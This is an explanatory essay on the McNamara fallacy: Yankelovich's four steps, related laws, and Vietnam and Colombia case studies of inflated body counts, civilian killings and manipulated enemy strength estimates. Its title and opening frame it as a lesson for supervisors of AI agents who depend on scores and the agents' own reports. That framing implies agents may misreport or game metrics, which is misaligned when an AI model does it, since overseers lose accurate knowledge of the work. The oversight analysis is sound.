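# The McNamara fallacy: steering a war, and AI agents, by reported metrics

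## What the McNamara fallacy is and where the name comes from

The McNamara fallacy is the error of basing decisions on what is easy to measure and coming to treat what is hard to measure as unimportant or nonexistent. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, who relied heavily on statistics to follow the Vietnam War. Doctors, teachers and managers have since applied the phrase to their own fields. People who supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, can make the same error. Supervisors see little of the work firsthand and rely on scores, activity counts and the agents' own reports.

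Suppose the manager of a home-care service wants her elderly clients to live well. She can easily find out how many visits each carer makes in a day, but not whether a client is lonely or whether the carer noticed that he had stopped eating. If she judges the service by visits alone, and in time comes to regard loneliness as not her concern, she commits the McNamara fallacy. The number of visits is an indicator, a number that people report to their superiors to stand for how well the work is going.

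Daniel Yankelovich, the American social scientist and opinion researcher who coined the phrase, described the fallacy in four steps. In the first, a manager measures whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich thought this was fine as far as it went, though it means the manager has chosen facts for convenience.

Next she disregards what she can't easily measure, or puts an arbitrary number on it, which Yankelovich called artificial and misleading. If she leaves loneliness out, anyone who looks for it on the page will see that it is missing. But if she has carers rate each client's happiness from one to five after a ten-minute visit, the score looks as reliable as the visit count, and a reader has no reason to suspect a gap.

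Then she presumes that what is hard to measure can't be very important, which Yankelovich called blindness. The difficulty of measuring loneliness is no evidence that it matters less to her clients, since it does the same harm whether or not she can count it. The last step is to hold that the unmeasured thing doesn't exist, which he called suicide. If she only ranked loneliness low, she could still move it up the list when her clients started to decline. Once she believes it doesn't exist, she will look for the cause among the figures she already has.

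Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces a shorter definition from a magazine article by Yankelovich. It says that people commit the fallacy when they face a complex problem full of intangibles and measure only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because the rest is difficult or because they assume that it is trivial or unreal. This definition is a little stricter than the four steps, since leaving out the hard parts only because they are difficult already counts as the fallacy. Jono's newsletter piece *The McNamara Fallacy* quotes Yankelovich on how little separates the stages. In his account, people admit that they can't put the intangibles on a computer, and soon they are ready to "measure what we can and forget about the intangibles".

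### The origin of the phrase

Yankelovich gave the four steps in a speech called "The New Odds", at a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. The trade magazine *Sales Management* printed the passage, with small changes of wording, on 15 November, in his article "Interpreting the New Life Styles". Zornow (1971), in *The Meaning of Marketing*, addressed the same club on the same day, which is consistent with the date and occasion of the speech. Writers often trace the steps to *Corporate Priorities*, a 1972 report that may well repeat the passage. Some add that Yankelovich wrote them in the aftermath of the Vietnam War, but American troops were still fighting there in autumn 1971, and Saigon did not fall until April 1975.

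His subject was marketing. He measured attitudes for a living and did not object to counting as such. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972), an essay on the ethics of marketing, cites a poll result from a talk he gave to the same club, quite possibly the same talk. Public confidence that business struck a good balance between profit and service had fallen from an average of 56 per cent in the years through 1969 to 29 per cent in 1970. He told his audience that business and government had been right to celebrate McNamara's methods, and he called McNamara himself brilliant and dedicated. He thought the fallacy arose when people took a good method to its logical extreme.

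One of Yankelovich's cases came from the Ford Motor Company, where he had done research during McNamara's time. According to Jono, Yankelovich presented figures on small cars along with findings about what the cars meant to the people who bought them. In this account, Ford threw out the findings about meaning and kept the demographic figures, which mattered less. The case shows that Yankelovich had more than the war in mind, but it is a researcher's account of how a client treated his own research, and he had an interest in the part that Ford discarded.

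In *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), the American historian David Hackett Fischer had already described a "quantitative fallacy", the mistake of treating facts as important in proportion to how easily they can be counted. Fischer was writing about how historians select evidence, but many writers now use his term and Yankelovich's as synonyms. Unlike Fischer, Yankelovich describes the steps by which a reasonable person gets from a harmless start to a ruinous end. Kelleher (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits the Anglo-Irish writer Charles Handy with later popularising the phrase "McNamara fallacy" in his book *The Empty Raincoat*.

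### Three failures that can occur separately

People who invoke the McNamara fallacy often conflate three problems an indicator can have. The home-care service can have any one of them without the other two.

An *invalid measure* is an indicator that doesn't track the goal. Suppose the carers log every visit truthfully and the manager still telephones the families each week, but the visits have become so short that clients are getting worse while the count goes up. The manager will learn of the trouble from the families, so the only fault is that the number of visits doesn't measure how well clients are doing. Some cancer specialists make this complaint about trials whose main result is progression-free survival, roughly the time before a tumour grows or spreads. Researchers can measure it sooner than they can establish whether a drug lets patients live longer or better, but a drug may improve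 progression-free survival without doing either.

A *corrupted report* is a false one. Suppose visits are long and useful, so that a true count of them would be an excellent guide to how the clients are doing, but some carers log visits they never made. The manager has chosen the right number and still telephones the families, who tell her that nobody came on a day when a visit was logged.

*Displaced judgement* occurs when the reader of an indicator stops seeking other knowledge. In this version the visits are useful and the log is accurate, but the manager has given up the telephone calls because she thinks the count is all she needs. Her clients are not harmed for now, but she has lost situated judgement, an assessment by someone who knows the particular place, people or task at first hand. If carers later cut their visits short or start to pad the log, she will have no way to find out.

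Yankelovich's four steps mainly describe how numbers displace judgement. The measure is often invalid as well, because someone who picks a number for its convenience will often pick a poor one. His account does not involve false reports, and a manager can commit the fallacy with honest figures. False reporting needs a different remedy. A better indicator does not prevent lying, and correcting every false entry in the log will not reveal that the manager is counting the wrong thing.

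### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and surrogation

Three related ideas come up in the same discussions. Goodhart's law holds that an indicator becomes less informative once people or systems are pushed to improve it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 after statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities tried to steer by them. Jono gives the popular wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If the home-care manager pays a bonus for visits, carers will make more visits but shorter ones, and the number of visits will no longer indicate good care. Goodhart's law depends on this pressure, but the McNamara fallacy can occur without it. A manager who reads the visit log in secret gives her carers no reason to change their behaviour, yet she can still convince herself that loneliness doesn't matter.

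The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social statistics in the 1970s. According to Campbell's law, the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Jono's example, police officers whose jobs depend on lower crime rates have a reason to record serious crimes as minor ones or leave them out. The law covers both corrupted reports and damage to the work itself, since officers busy with the statistics have less time to investigate burglaries. It concerns the people an indicator is used to judge, whereas the McNamara fallacy is a mistake by the person who reads the indicator.

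Surrogation, a term from research on management accounting, is the closest of the three. It means coming to treat an indicator as if it were the thing it stands for, whereas the worst part of the McNamara fallacy is disregarding things that aren't measured. A manager who says "care is up four per cent" when visits are up four per cent has surrogated, but if she still worries about staff morale, for which she has no number, she has avoided the McNamara fallacy in that respect. Another manager who knows that visits are only a rough guide to care, but ignores morale because she has no figure for it, has committed the fallacy without surrogation. The two often occur together.

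### McNamara before Vietnam

McNamara was teaching at the Harvard Business School in the spring of 1942 when his dean advised him to join Stat Control, a group of statistical experts in the Army's air arm led by Charles "Tex" Thornton. A former under secretary of state who worked closely with McNamara from 1961 to 1966 described the group's methods in The New York Review of Books, in a review of Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara. The analysts studied the combat records of the B-17 and B-24 bombers and concluded that the B-17 was more effective and that the Air Force could curtail production of the B-24. Later they worked out that sending the newer B-29 to the Pacific, instead of moving B-17s there from England, could save about 70 per cent in lives, aircraft, fuel and ground crew.

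Such problems suited the method because everyone agreed on the goal, and what mattered most, including losses and fuel, was countable. Thornton's group also guarded against corrupted reports by placing its own officers throughout the organisation so that the people at the top would get honest data.

When the war ended, Thornton and nine of his team went together to Ford, which badly needed reorganising. McNamara rose to become the company's president. He believed that all organisations beyond a certain size were alike, and he named Ford, the Catholic Church and the Department of Defense as examples. On that view, a manager can run any of them from the top by the same methods, and knowing the particular business matters less. His critics at Ford thought he lacked that knowledge. Invention and Technology's *The Outsider* reports that he wanted to save money by replacing the usual three-speed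 transmission with a sluggish two-speed one. It also reports that he once proposed building cars in two pieces, painting them and then welding them together, because the company's old drying ovens were too small for a whole body. The magazine calls his ignorance of cars the stuff of legend in Detroit, so such stories may be exaggerated. According to Shapley, he was wrongly blamed for the Edsel, Ford's famous commercial failure, and had opposed the idea.

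John F. Kennedy made Robert McNamara Secretary of Defense in 1961. McNamara accepted on condition that he could run the department as he saw fit and choose his own people. He introduced systems analysis, in which an analyst states an objective, lists the ways of reaching it, estimates the cost and effectiveness of each, and compares them. For example, an analyst could compare the Navy's missiles with the Air Force's bombers for the same job. The economist Alain Enthoven headed the staff that did this work.

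Careful checking served McNamara well at first. During the 1960 election campaign, prominent figures had insisted that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. McNamara looked into it and found no such gap. He concluded that the real weakness was that a Soviet attack could destroy American bombers, and he sped up production of missiles for submarines.

The reviewer of Shapley's book had also worked for more than ten years with Jean Monnet, the French official behind European integration, who began every new problem by drawing up a balance sheet of needs and resources. The reviewer thought Monnet was as committed to numbers as McNamara, but combined them with an acute sense of public opinion and of what was politically possible.

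Systems analysis was largely a method for buying weapons and planning forces, not for directing the war. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of a book that Enthoven co-wrote, reports that his staff had no part in the major decisions on Vietnam, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, brushed aside the informal studies it offered. Enthoven was defending his own office, so he had reason to play down its influence.

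### A war without front lines

France ruled Vietnam as a colony until a communist-led army defeated the French in 1954. The Geneva Accords of that year divided the country in two. A communist government in Hanoi ruled the north, with Soviet and Chinese support. The United States backed an anti-communist government in Saigon, in the south. Southern insurgents, whom their opponents called the Viet Cong, fought the Saigon government. Hanoi directed and supplied them, and later sent its own regular troops.

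Under the accords, the United States kept a military advisory group of about seven hundred men in the south. In October 1961 Kennedy sent a mission to see what more South Vietnam needed. The mission recommended an initial force of no more than eight thousand, according to the review of Shapley's book, and judged that the risk of backing into a major Asian war was present but "not impressive". The first American combat units landed in 1965, and by the end of 1968 more than half a million American troops were in the country. Their headquarters in Saigon was the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam, or MACV.

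In the Second World War, newspaper readers could follow the Allied advance across France towards the Rhine on a map. The Allies generally kept the ground they took, so the front line was a fair guide to who was winning. The Vietnam War had no such front line. American troops could win a fight in a valley and leave, and the Viet Cong could return the following week. A village might answer to a government official by day and pay taxes to the insurgents at night. The US government had ruled out invading North Vietnam, partly for fear of bringing China into the war, so the army had no enemy capital to advance on either.

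The war's outcome depended heavily on things that few people in MACV could observe: what farmers thought of the Saigon government, how well that government worked outside the cities, and how much loss Hanoi would accept. Some Americans came to know a district well, but most went home after a one-year tour. MACV still had to tell Washington how the war was going, and it could send counts of bombing sorties, captured weapons, hamlets under government control and, most prominently, the enemy dead that units reported after an action, known as the body count.

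## The body count as a measure of progress in Vietnam

The body count mattered more than any other number MACV sent to Washington because of how the United States had chosen to fight. According to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, American commanders could not invade the north and hoped to win largely by attrition, which means destroying enemy forces faster than the other side can replace them. If communist forces in the south kept shrinking, Hanoi might conclude that victory was impossible and stop fighting.

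### Attrition and the crossover point

In February 1966 President Lyndon Johnson met General William Westmoreland, the commander of MACV, at a conference in Honolulu. According to *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Westmoreland there to raise the share of South Vietnam's people living in secure areas, deny more base areas to the Viet Cong, and wear down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could field men. Westmoreland put attrition first and left pacification, the effort to bring villages under secure government control, for later.

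Officers used the term "crossover point" for the moment when enemy losses exceeded replacements. Replacements came from recruitment in the south and from infiltration, the movement of soldiers down from the north. MACV had to estimate both because Americans could not observe either.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American units report 10,000 enemy dead over some months while the enemy recruits and infiltrates 8,000 replacements. The enemy seems to have shrunk by 2,000, and the war seems to have passed the crossover point. But if a fifth of the reported deaths are false, the enemy has not shrunk at all, and if a quarter are false, only 7,500 died and the enemy has grown by 500. Modest errors matter this much because the crossover point depends on a small difference between two large numbers. An error in the estimate of replacements can have the same effect.

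Deaths that nobody saw have the opposite effect, because they are missing from the count. If another 3,000 enemy soldiers died unseen, the true loss in the example is 10,500, and the enemy force has shrunk by 2,500 after all. An analyst who corrected only for false reports could therefore still be wrong about whether the enemy was growing or shrinking.

Daddis studies the Army's attempts to measure pacification and the training of South Vietnamese troops as well as enemy deaths. He calls it an inaccurate simplification to say, as many histories do, that the Army simply used body counts to judge its progress. The Army produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day, more than anyone could analyse effectively, according to HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam*, a review of the book that grew out of his dissertation. Enemy deaths were still especially important among these figures,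 because the Army needed them to tell whether its strategy of attrition was working.

### From the firefight to Washington

After a fight, the unit involved was supposed to walk over the ground and count the enemy dead. But the enemy often carried away their dead, and it was seldom practical to inspect an area after artillery or aircraft had struck it. Sometimes the fighting made a search too dangerous.

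Headquarters wanted a body count even when commanders didn't have one. H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, commanded a battalion in Vietnam. *The War in Numbers* quotes him recalling that people would radio him after a battle to ask for the body count. When he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would give them a figure such as 250 so they would leave him alone. Officials further up the chain of command could not tell his guess from a real count.

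The body count also included civilians. Guerrillas often dressed like farmers, and some officers counted villagers who had died in the crossfire as enemy troops. In free-fire zones, where commanders allowed troops to fire on anyone they saw, American forces assumed everyone they killed was an enemy. Philip Caputo, a Marine officer who became a journalist, wrote in his memoir *A Rumor of War* that his men treated any dead Vietnamese as Viet Cong. After American soldiers murdered several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in March 1968, the Army at first reported 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons.

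Even an honest soldier could produce a misleading count. If he found twelve bodies and reported twelve, his count was accurate, but his superiors still needed someone who knew the village to tell them how many of the dead had been fighters.

The body count could also change as it passed up the chain of command. One company commander said that after a battle near Dak To in 1967, in which 78 Americans died, the survivors found ten enemy bodies. The official report listed 475, and he blamed Westmoreland personally for the change. This is one man's testimony about one battle, and he had lost comrades in it, but it shows how little a unit in the field could do about a count once its superiors had control of it.

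At headquarters in Saigon, MACV then added an estimate for the wounded. For every 100 known enemy dead, it assumed that another 28 had died of their wounds after evacuation or been permanently disabled, a number it raised to 35 by 1967. Some allowance for these losses was reasonable, but the formula also inflated any false counts, so that 100 invented bodies became 135 enemy losses. MACV told its readers that the totals rested primarily on the body count, and officials in Washington received one figure that combined real bodies with guesses, dead civilians and an assumption about the wounded.

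The same headquarters counted its own side's dead much more accurately. According to *The War in Numbers*, the weekly figures for Americans killed were quite accurate, but the daily figures were not, because an office at MACV could include only the deaths whose paperwork had already reached it. President Johnson received the daily figures and probably did not understand that they often fell well below the real toll. Waiting a few days for the remaining reports would correct these figures, but not the count of enemy dead.

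### How careers depended on the count

MACV put heavy pressure on commanders to report high counts, and officers who did not harmed their chances of promotion. Douglas Kinnard, an operations analyst at MACV who later became a general, once overheard a senior general discussing the body count with a promising brigade commander, a colonel. The colonel said that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and the general replied that brigade commanders weren't. Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), repeats his account.

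Officers typically held a command for about six months, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. With so little time, a commander who reported modest but honest numbers might have no second chance to impress his superiors. If he padded his count instead, he would probably have left before anyone noticed that the enemy in his area was as strong as ever.

The pressure to produce a high body count varied. Ricks, a journalist who wrote a history of American generalship, quotes General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division. Weyand said he neither knew his division's body count nor cared much about it, and he disliked the strategy of attrition. His ability to ignore the number suggests that other generals had some choice about how hard to push for it.

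An indicator could also distort operations without anyone lying, as Goodhart's law predicts. In 1964 American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began to judge coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. A Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols said his vessels concentrated on crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and spent less time in areas where they were more likely to find insurgents. The body count had a similar effect on ground operations, with deadlier results. One general later wrote that he shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

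### Kinnard's survey of the generals

Kinnard left the Army in 1970 and became a professor of political science. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. He published the results in *The War Managers* in 1977. Jones, a fellow of the US Army War College, reports that 64 per cent completed the questionnaire, while the bookseller World of Books gives 67 per cent in its description of the book, so between 111 and 116 generals replied.

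Of those who replied, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated". In answer to a separate question about the kill ratio, 55 per cent called it a "misleading device to estimate progress". The kill ratio compares enemy dead with the dead on one's own side, so any error in the body count also affects the ratio.

Some later accounts say that 61 per cent of the generals found the counts "grossly exaggerated". That is a stronger claim than saying the counts were often inflated, because a unit can inflate its count often but only slightly. The wording seems to come from Kinnard himself, who used it when he described his survey to The Washington Post. He may have combined the percentage with a comment from one respondent, who wrote that many units grossly exaggerated their counts, mainly because people like McNamara and Westmoreland took such an interest in them.

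The survey is good evidence that many senior commanders thought the body counts were unreliable. These men had risen through the system that produced them, so they had little reason to discredit it. In written comments, one called the false reporting a blot on the Army's honour, and another said many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their commands.

Kinnard's survey is weaker evidence about how much false counting took place. Generals seldom saw anyone count bodies, and more than a third of the generals Kinnard approached may not have answered. If none of those who did not answer shared the majority's view, the proportion who thought the counts were often inflated would fall to about 40 per cent. Kinnard also surveyed the generals after American combat troops had left, so the answers do not show how many doubted the figures while they were still passing them on.

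### The Army's 1970 study of its own officers

The Army had already heard similar complaints from below. In April 1970 Westmoreland, by then the Army's Chief of Staff, ordered an inquiry into the ethics and competence of its officers. This led to the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), which collected questionnaires from 415 officers at Army schools. About 250 of them also took part in group discussions.

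A panel of judges sorted the officers' written answers into themes. The most common complaint about the gap between the Army's ideals and its practice was the distortion of reports, which came up in 189 of the 415 responses. Officers most often mentioned the efficiency report, the written rating on which their promotion depended. The researchers also listed body counts, figures on soldiers absent without leave, and reports on pacification as examples. The figure of 189 therefore doesn't show how many officers said body counts were false.

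When the officers explained why such things happened, they cited unrealistic goals or quotas in 126 responses and statistical pressure in 84. One major wrote that an honest commander who reported his absentees got into trouble while a dishonest one got promoted. Superiors evidently judged officers by numbers well beyond combat. A captain complained that they judged his leadership partly by how many of his soldiers bought savings bonds or gave to charity.

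In the passage that later writers quote most often, young officers from the combat branches described receiving quotas for enemy dead and orders to go out and recount until they had enough. Their dominant response was that nobody in the field believed the body count. These officers were close to the counting, but the passage does not show how many of them had received a quota or how widespread the practice was.

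Lieutenant colonels and colonels made up 69 per cent of the questionnaire respondents, although some accounts also describe the whole study as a survey of junior officers. Another much-quoted line, that statistical indicators such as the body count "tempt officers to cheat", was one of ten statements the researchers wrote before the discussions. The discussion leaders then rated how strongly each group felt about it.

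The War College did not claim that its sample was representative. Many of the officers had above-average records, and the researchers mostly gathered perceptions and did not check reports against events. They also could not tell whether the misuse of statistics caused dishonest reporting or resulted from inexperienced management. They still recommended that the Army remove statistical competition between units wherever possible and publicly acknowledge that no set of statistics can fully measure human activity.

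### False reports and uncounted dead

*The War in Numbers* disputes that the United States greatly overstated the total number of enemy dead. American and South Vietnamese troops probably had a chance to see the bodies of fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died. Many of the rest died under bombing or shellfire, or of disease, and comrades removed others from the battlefield. On this view, the uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the falsely counted ones, and may have outnumbered them.

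The available totals are consistent with that view but don't prove it. The Pentagon's official figure for communist forces killed from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765, though Defense Department officials thought it should be reduced by about 30 per cent. Vietnam's government later reported 849,018 military dead from 1955 to 1975, about a third of them from causes other than combat. It also lists more than 300,000 soldiers as missing, which supports the idea that many died where Americans could not count them.

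Even a total that was roughly right by accident was of little use to a commander, because the two errors occurred in different places. Officers filed false reports where they were under the most pressure, while deaths went uncounted where bombs and shells fell far from any infantry. If Westmoreland had wanted to know which division or tactic was working, he could not have relied on these errors to cancel out.

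### Why an accurate count would also have misled

Even if MACV had known of every enemy death and had counted no civilians, attrition would still have depended on whether American forces could make the enemy lose more men than he could replace. The enemy, however, had considerable control over when he fought.

Enthoven's systems analysts at the Pentagon studied accounts of 56 firefights in 1966 involving an American platoon or larger unit. In 44 of them, or 79 per cent, the enemy had prepared the encounter or had the advantage of surprise. Enemy forces attacked an American position or landing zone, ambushed or surrounded a moving unit, or waited in fortifications that the Americans did not know about. Only five of the fights were American ambushes. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, gives a similar figure for the war more generally, saying that the enemy chose the time and place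 of about three-quarters of encounters, but it does not make the figure's source clear.

In May 1967, Enthoven wrote in a memorandum to McNamara that the enemy had started the shooting in over 90 per cent of company-sized firefights. Enemy losses therefore rose and fell with the enemy's own decisions about whether to fight, and Enthoven thought Hanoi could probably hold them to about 2,000 a week however many troops the Americans sent. In the most optimistic case, sending another 200,000 Americans would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week, some 400 more than the enemy could sustain. At that rate, attrition would take ten years to wipe out the enemy.

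Fifty-six firefights are a small sample, and the side that fires first does not always control a battle. American commanders often sent infantry out hoping the enemy would attack and expose himself to artillery and aircraft, so some of these fights went as the Americans wanted. But the enemy could choose not to attack. If he lost too many men in one season, he could avoid large battles, retreat across the Cambodian or Laotian border and rebuild. When he did choose a major battle, as in the Tet Offensive of early 1968, his losses rose sharply.

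This makes the body count hard to interpret even when it is correct. A low count could mean that the enemy was nearly beaten or was resting before an offensive. A high count could mean that American tactics were working or that the enemy felt strong enough to attack. Heavy losses did matter, and Jones writes that the fighting at Tet eviscerated the Viet Cong. But the enemy had chosen to launch that offensive, and North Vietnamese troops carried on the war after it.

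The strategy also assumed that Hanoi would give up at some level of loss that the United States could inflict, but commanders could not judge that level from the body count alone. General William DePuy, a leading advocate of attrition, conceded decades later that he and his colleagues had not understood how much loss the North Vietnamese would accept. General Bruce Palmer agreed, and Ricks reports that he also admitted they had misjudged how long the American public would support such a war.

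A third difficulty was that killing many enemy soldiers in a successful battle could leave the larger problem untouched, as happened in Operation Attleboro in the autumn of 1966. Westmoreland sent forces into Tay Ninh province, near the Cambodian border, to destroy a Viet Cong division. The operation eventually involved 18 American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions, and aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. For 6 November the Americans recorded 170 enemy casualties, against one of their own soldiers killed and 23 wounded. DePuy, who had taken command of the fighting, was extremely satisfied with the results.

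Daddis uses Attleboro to illustrate how short-lived such gains were. While the Americans hunted for large units, they overlooked the political organisation in the villages that gave the Viet Cong much of their power. He distinguishes an army's effectiveness in battle from its progress towards the aim of the war. In Tay Ninh the Americans could win a battle by any ordinary standard without bringing the nearby villages under Saigon's control.

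The body count was therefore an invalid measure as well as, very often, a corrupted report.

### Operation Speedy Express

Both faults appeared on a large scale in the Mekong Delta, a densely populated farming region south of Saigon. The 9th Infantry Division fought Operation Speedy Express there from December 1968 to May 1969. Major General Julian Ewell, who commanded the division for most of that time, was known for demanding high body counts. Chuck Hagel, who served under him as a sergeant and later became Secretary of Defense, recalled that commanding officers used the count to measure a unit's success.

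The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, or one weapon for every 14 or 15 bodies. The weapons count is a useful check on the body count because soldiers could hand over a captured rifle for inspection, which made it harder to invent. American officials already had far more reliable figures for captured weapons than for enemy losses in the first half of the 1960s. If nearly all the dead had been armed fighters, the division would probably have collected many more weapons.

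The division explained the gap by saying that it had killed many people at night or from helicopters, when troops could not easily search the ground, and that some guerrillas did not carry weapons of their own. Weapons could also disappear into canals and flooded fields. These factors probably account for part of the gap, but they would also make it harder for a pilot or gunner to know whether the people below were fighters. The number of weapons alone cannot show how many of the dead were civilians.

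An inspector general's review later estimated that the operation had caused between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. Casualties can include the wounded, though writers often report the figure as civilian deaths, and the division may not have included all of these people in its body count. If they had all died and been counted as enemy dead, civilians would have made up between 46 and 64 per cent of the division's total, so these percentages are upper limits.

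Ewell and his former chief of staff, Ira Hunt, defended the division's methods in *Sharpening the Combat Edge*, which the Army published in 1974. They described how analysis had helped the division put more men in the field and get more use from its helicopters. One study of the skin diseases that disabled infantrymen in flooded rice fields found that the danger rose sharply after about two days in the water, so the division limited how long its men stayed in and gave them time to dry out. The problem suited measurement for the same reasons as the bomber problems that McNamara's wartime colleagues had studied.

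Ewell and Hunt extended the same approach to killing. They denied that the division had been obsessed with the body count and argued that constant pressure on enemy units brought security to the people of the delta. They also graded units by kill ratio. The historical American average was about ten enemy dead for each American, and they considered a unit highly skilled if its ratio was fifty or more.

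Their case for measurement is sound where the measure separates good work from bad, as it did with the infantrymen's feet, but the kill ratio did not reliably do so. A unit could raise its ratio by learning to surprise armed guerrillas at night, or by shooting farmers, who could not shoot back. An officer who saw the ratio rise from ten to fifty could not tell which had happened without asking who the dead were.

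It is also hard to say how much the pressure for a high body count contributed to civilian deaths. The 9th Division used heavy firepower in a crowded region, and many villagers might have died even under a commander who cared less about numbers. Isolating the effect of the pressure would require comparing Speedy Express with operations by a similar division, in similar country, whose officers had less to gain from a high count, and the operation itself provides no such comparison.

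### Rewards for kills in Colombia

A later war in Colombia comes closer to providing one. During the 2000s the Colombian government, which was fighting left-wing guerrillas, rewarded soldiers for enemy dead with money, leave and better chances of promotion. Some soldiers responded by murdering civilians and presenting them as guerrillas killed in combat. They lured poor young men away from home with offers of work, shot them and dressed the bodies in guerrilla clothing. Colombians call these victims "false positives". A special court that investigates crimes from the conflict has put their number at 6,402 from 2002 to 2008.

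The economist Daron Acemoglu and four colleagues studied the killings in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (2020). Colonels commanded some of Colombia's brigades and generals commanded others. A colonel who hoped to become a general had more to gain from a high count than a general did. The economists therefore compared municipalities where colonels led more of the brigades with those where generals did, looking at how the number of false positives changed after the government strengthened the rewards.

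They found that false positives increased more where colonels had a larger share of the commands, and where local courts were weak and soldiers had less reason to fear prosecution. The comparison is of changes over time, so lasting differences between regions cannot easily explain the result. But the army did not assign commanders at random, so something else may have changed at the same time where colonels served.

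The finding about colonels is directly relevant to Vietnam because officers there also competed for promotion by reporting enemy dead. But it can't be used to estimate the rate of false counting in the 9th Division, since the Colombian rewards included cash and the two armies worked under different courts and commanders. The economists also examined whether the rewards had helped to win the war. They found no discernible improvement in security in the municipalities with more colonels, and the local courts there had become worse.

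## The 1967 dispute over how many enemy fighters there were

To judge attrition, a commander needs to know the size of the enemy force as well as the number of its dead. In the spring of 1967, officials in Washington put enemy deaths at 1,500 to 2,000 a week and enemy strength in South Vietnam at 287,000. On those figures, the enemy was losing between 27 and 36 per cent of its force each year. If the enemy had 600,000 people, as one CIA analyst had concluded, the same deaths came to only 13 to 17 per cent, and it could probably replace its losses more easily.

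Commanders also compared their own numbers with the enemy's to work out how many troops they needed. According to *Week of December 21*, from the US government's Vietnam War Commemoration, a larger and growing enemy would have meant that the United States had to send more troops or quit the war.

### Whom to count as the enemy

MACV and the CIA largely agreed about the regular troops in the enemy's order of battle, the official estimate of its units and numbers. *SNIE 14.3-1-67*, an intelligence estimate from August 1967, puts these troops at about 121,000, with 55,000 in North Vietnamese units and 66,000 in Viet Cong units.

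The disagreement was about everyone else. Guerrillas were mostly full-time and fought in small groups, often near their homes. Political cadres governed Viet Cong-held areas and mobilised people for the war. The village militia, which the Americans called self-defence forces, were part-timers who built bunkers, warned of approaching troops and defended their own villages. American analysts often grouped guerrillas and militia as "irregulars".

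Whether a count of enemy fighters should include a farmer who digs bunkers and stands guard one night a week depends on what the count is for. An officer protecting a distant airfield can leave her out because she will not leave her village, but an officer sending troops into that village has to include her. Anyone estimating how long the enemy can keep replacing its dead also has to include her, because the Viet Cong moved some militia members up into the guerrillas and some guerrillas up into the regular units.

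MACV at first counted the militia. Sam Adams (1984) recalled in *Oral History Transcript* that MACV's order of battle included them alongside the soldiers and guerrillas when he began work on Vietnam as a CIA analyst in August 1965.

### Sam Adams and the captured documents

From the second half of 1965, American troops captured large numbers of Viet Cong documents, some of which recorded enemy numbers. Adams compared them with the American estimates. In the coastal province of Phu Yen, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration, the CIA estimated 1,400 communists, while the Viet Cong listed 11,000. In August 1966 Adams circulated a memorandum arguing that the American estimate of the national total might be too low by as many as 200,000. By December he had put the total at 600,000.

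The fullest official account of what followed is Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history published by the CIA. Ford had been a senior CIA analyst, and he presents MACV's arguments mostly as CIA officers reported them. He acknowledges that his involvement in some of the events he describes is a hazard to scholarship, though he was serving abroad during this dispute.

Ford shows that Adams was not alone, though Adams later claimed he was. In May 1967 the CIA told the State Department that the enemy probably had about 500,000 people, while MACV's total was 292,000. Most of the gap came from the irregulars, whom MACV had put at 112,760 for more than a year and a half. George Allen, a CIA analyst who supported Adams, traced that estimate to a "guesstimate" his own team had made in Saigon in early 1962. Such an exact figure could easily have led readers to think that somebody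 had counted the irregulars.

The captured documents were better evidence than a guess made five years earlier, but they were still reports from officials to their superiors. Adams thought Viet Cong personnel records were essentially honest, though he conceded that some officials had probably inflated their numbers to make themselves look good.

### The conferences of 1967

In February 1967, analysts from MACV, the CIA and other agencies met in Honolulu to agree on definitions and methods. There they learned of an unpublished MACV study that estimated the number of irregulars at 198,000, but MACV kept its old total.

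CIA director Richard Helms wanted a single set of figures for a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a report to the President and his advisers from all the intelligence agencies. In June he called the dispute "the most important disagreement about the war". In July Colonel Gaines Hawkins, the head of MACV's order of battle section, privately told Allen that he agreed with the CIA's estimate of 500,000. Hawkins said he could not accept it officially because his command required him to keep the total within 300,000.

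By then, MACV's own researchers were making this limit hard to keep. A MACV draft dated 1 September put the irregulars at about 185,000, including 120,000 militia. On 20 August General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, had warned in a cable that including the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. MACV had been giving reporters a total of about 299,000. Abrams wrote that MACV had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion". He recommended leaving the militia out of the total.

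Leaving out the militia would let MACV accept higher figures for other groups while keeping the total near 300,000. The old figure of 112,760 irregulars had covered both guerrillas and militia, but the new draft counted only 65,000 guerrillas.

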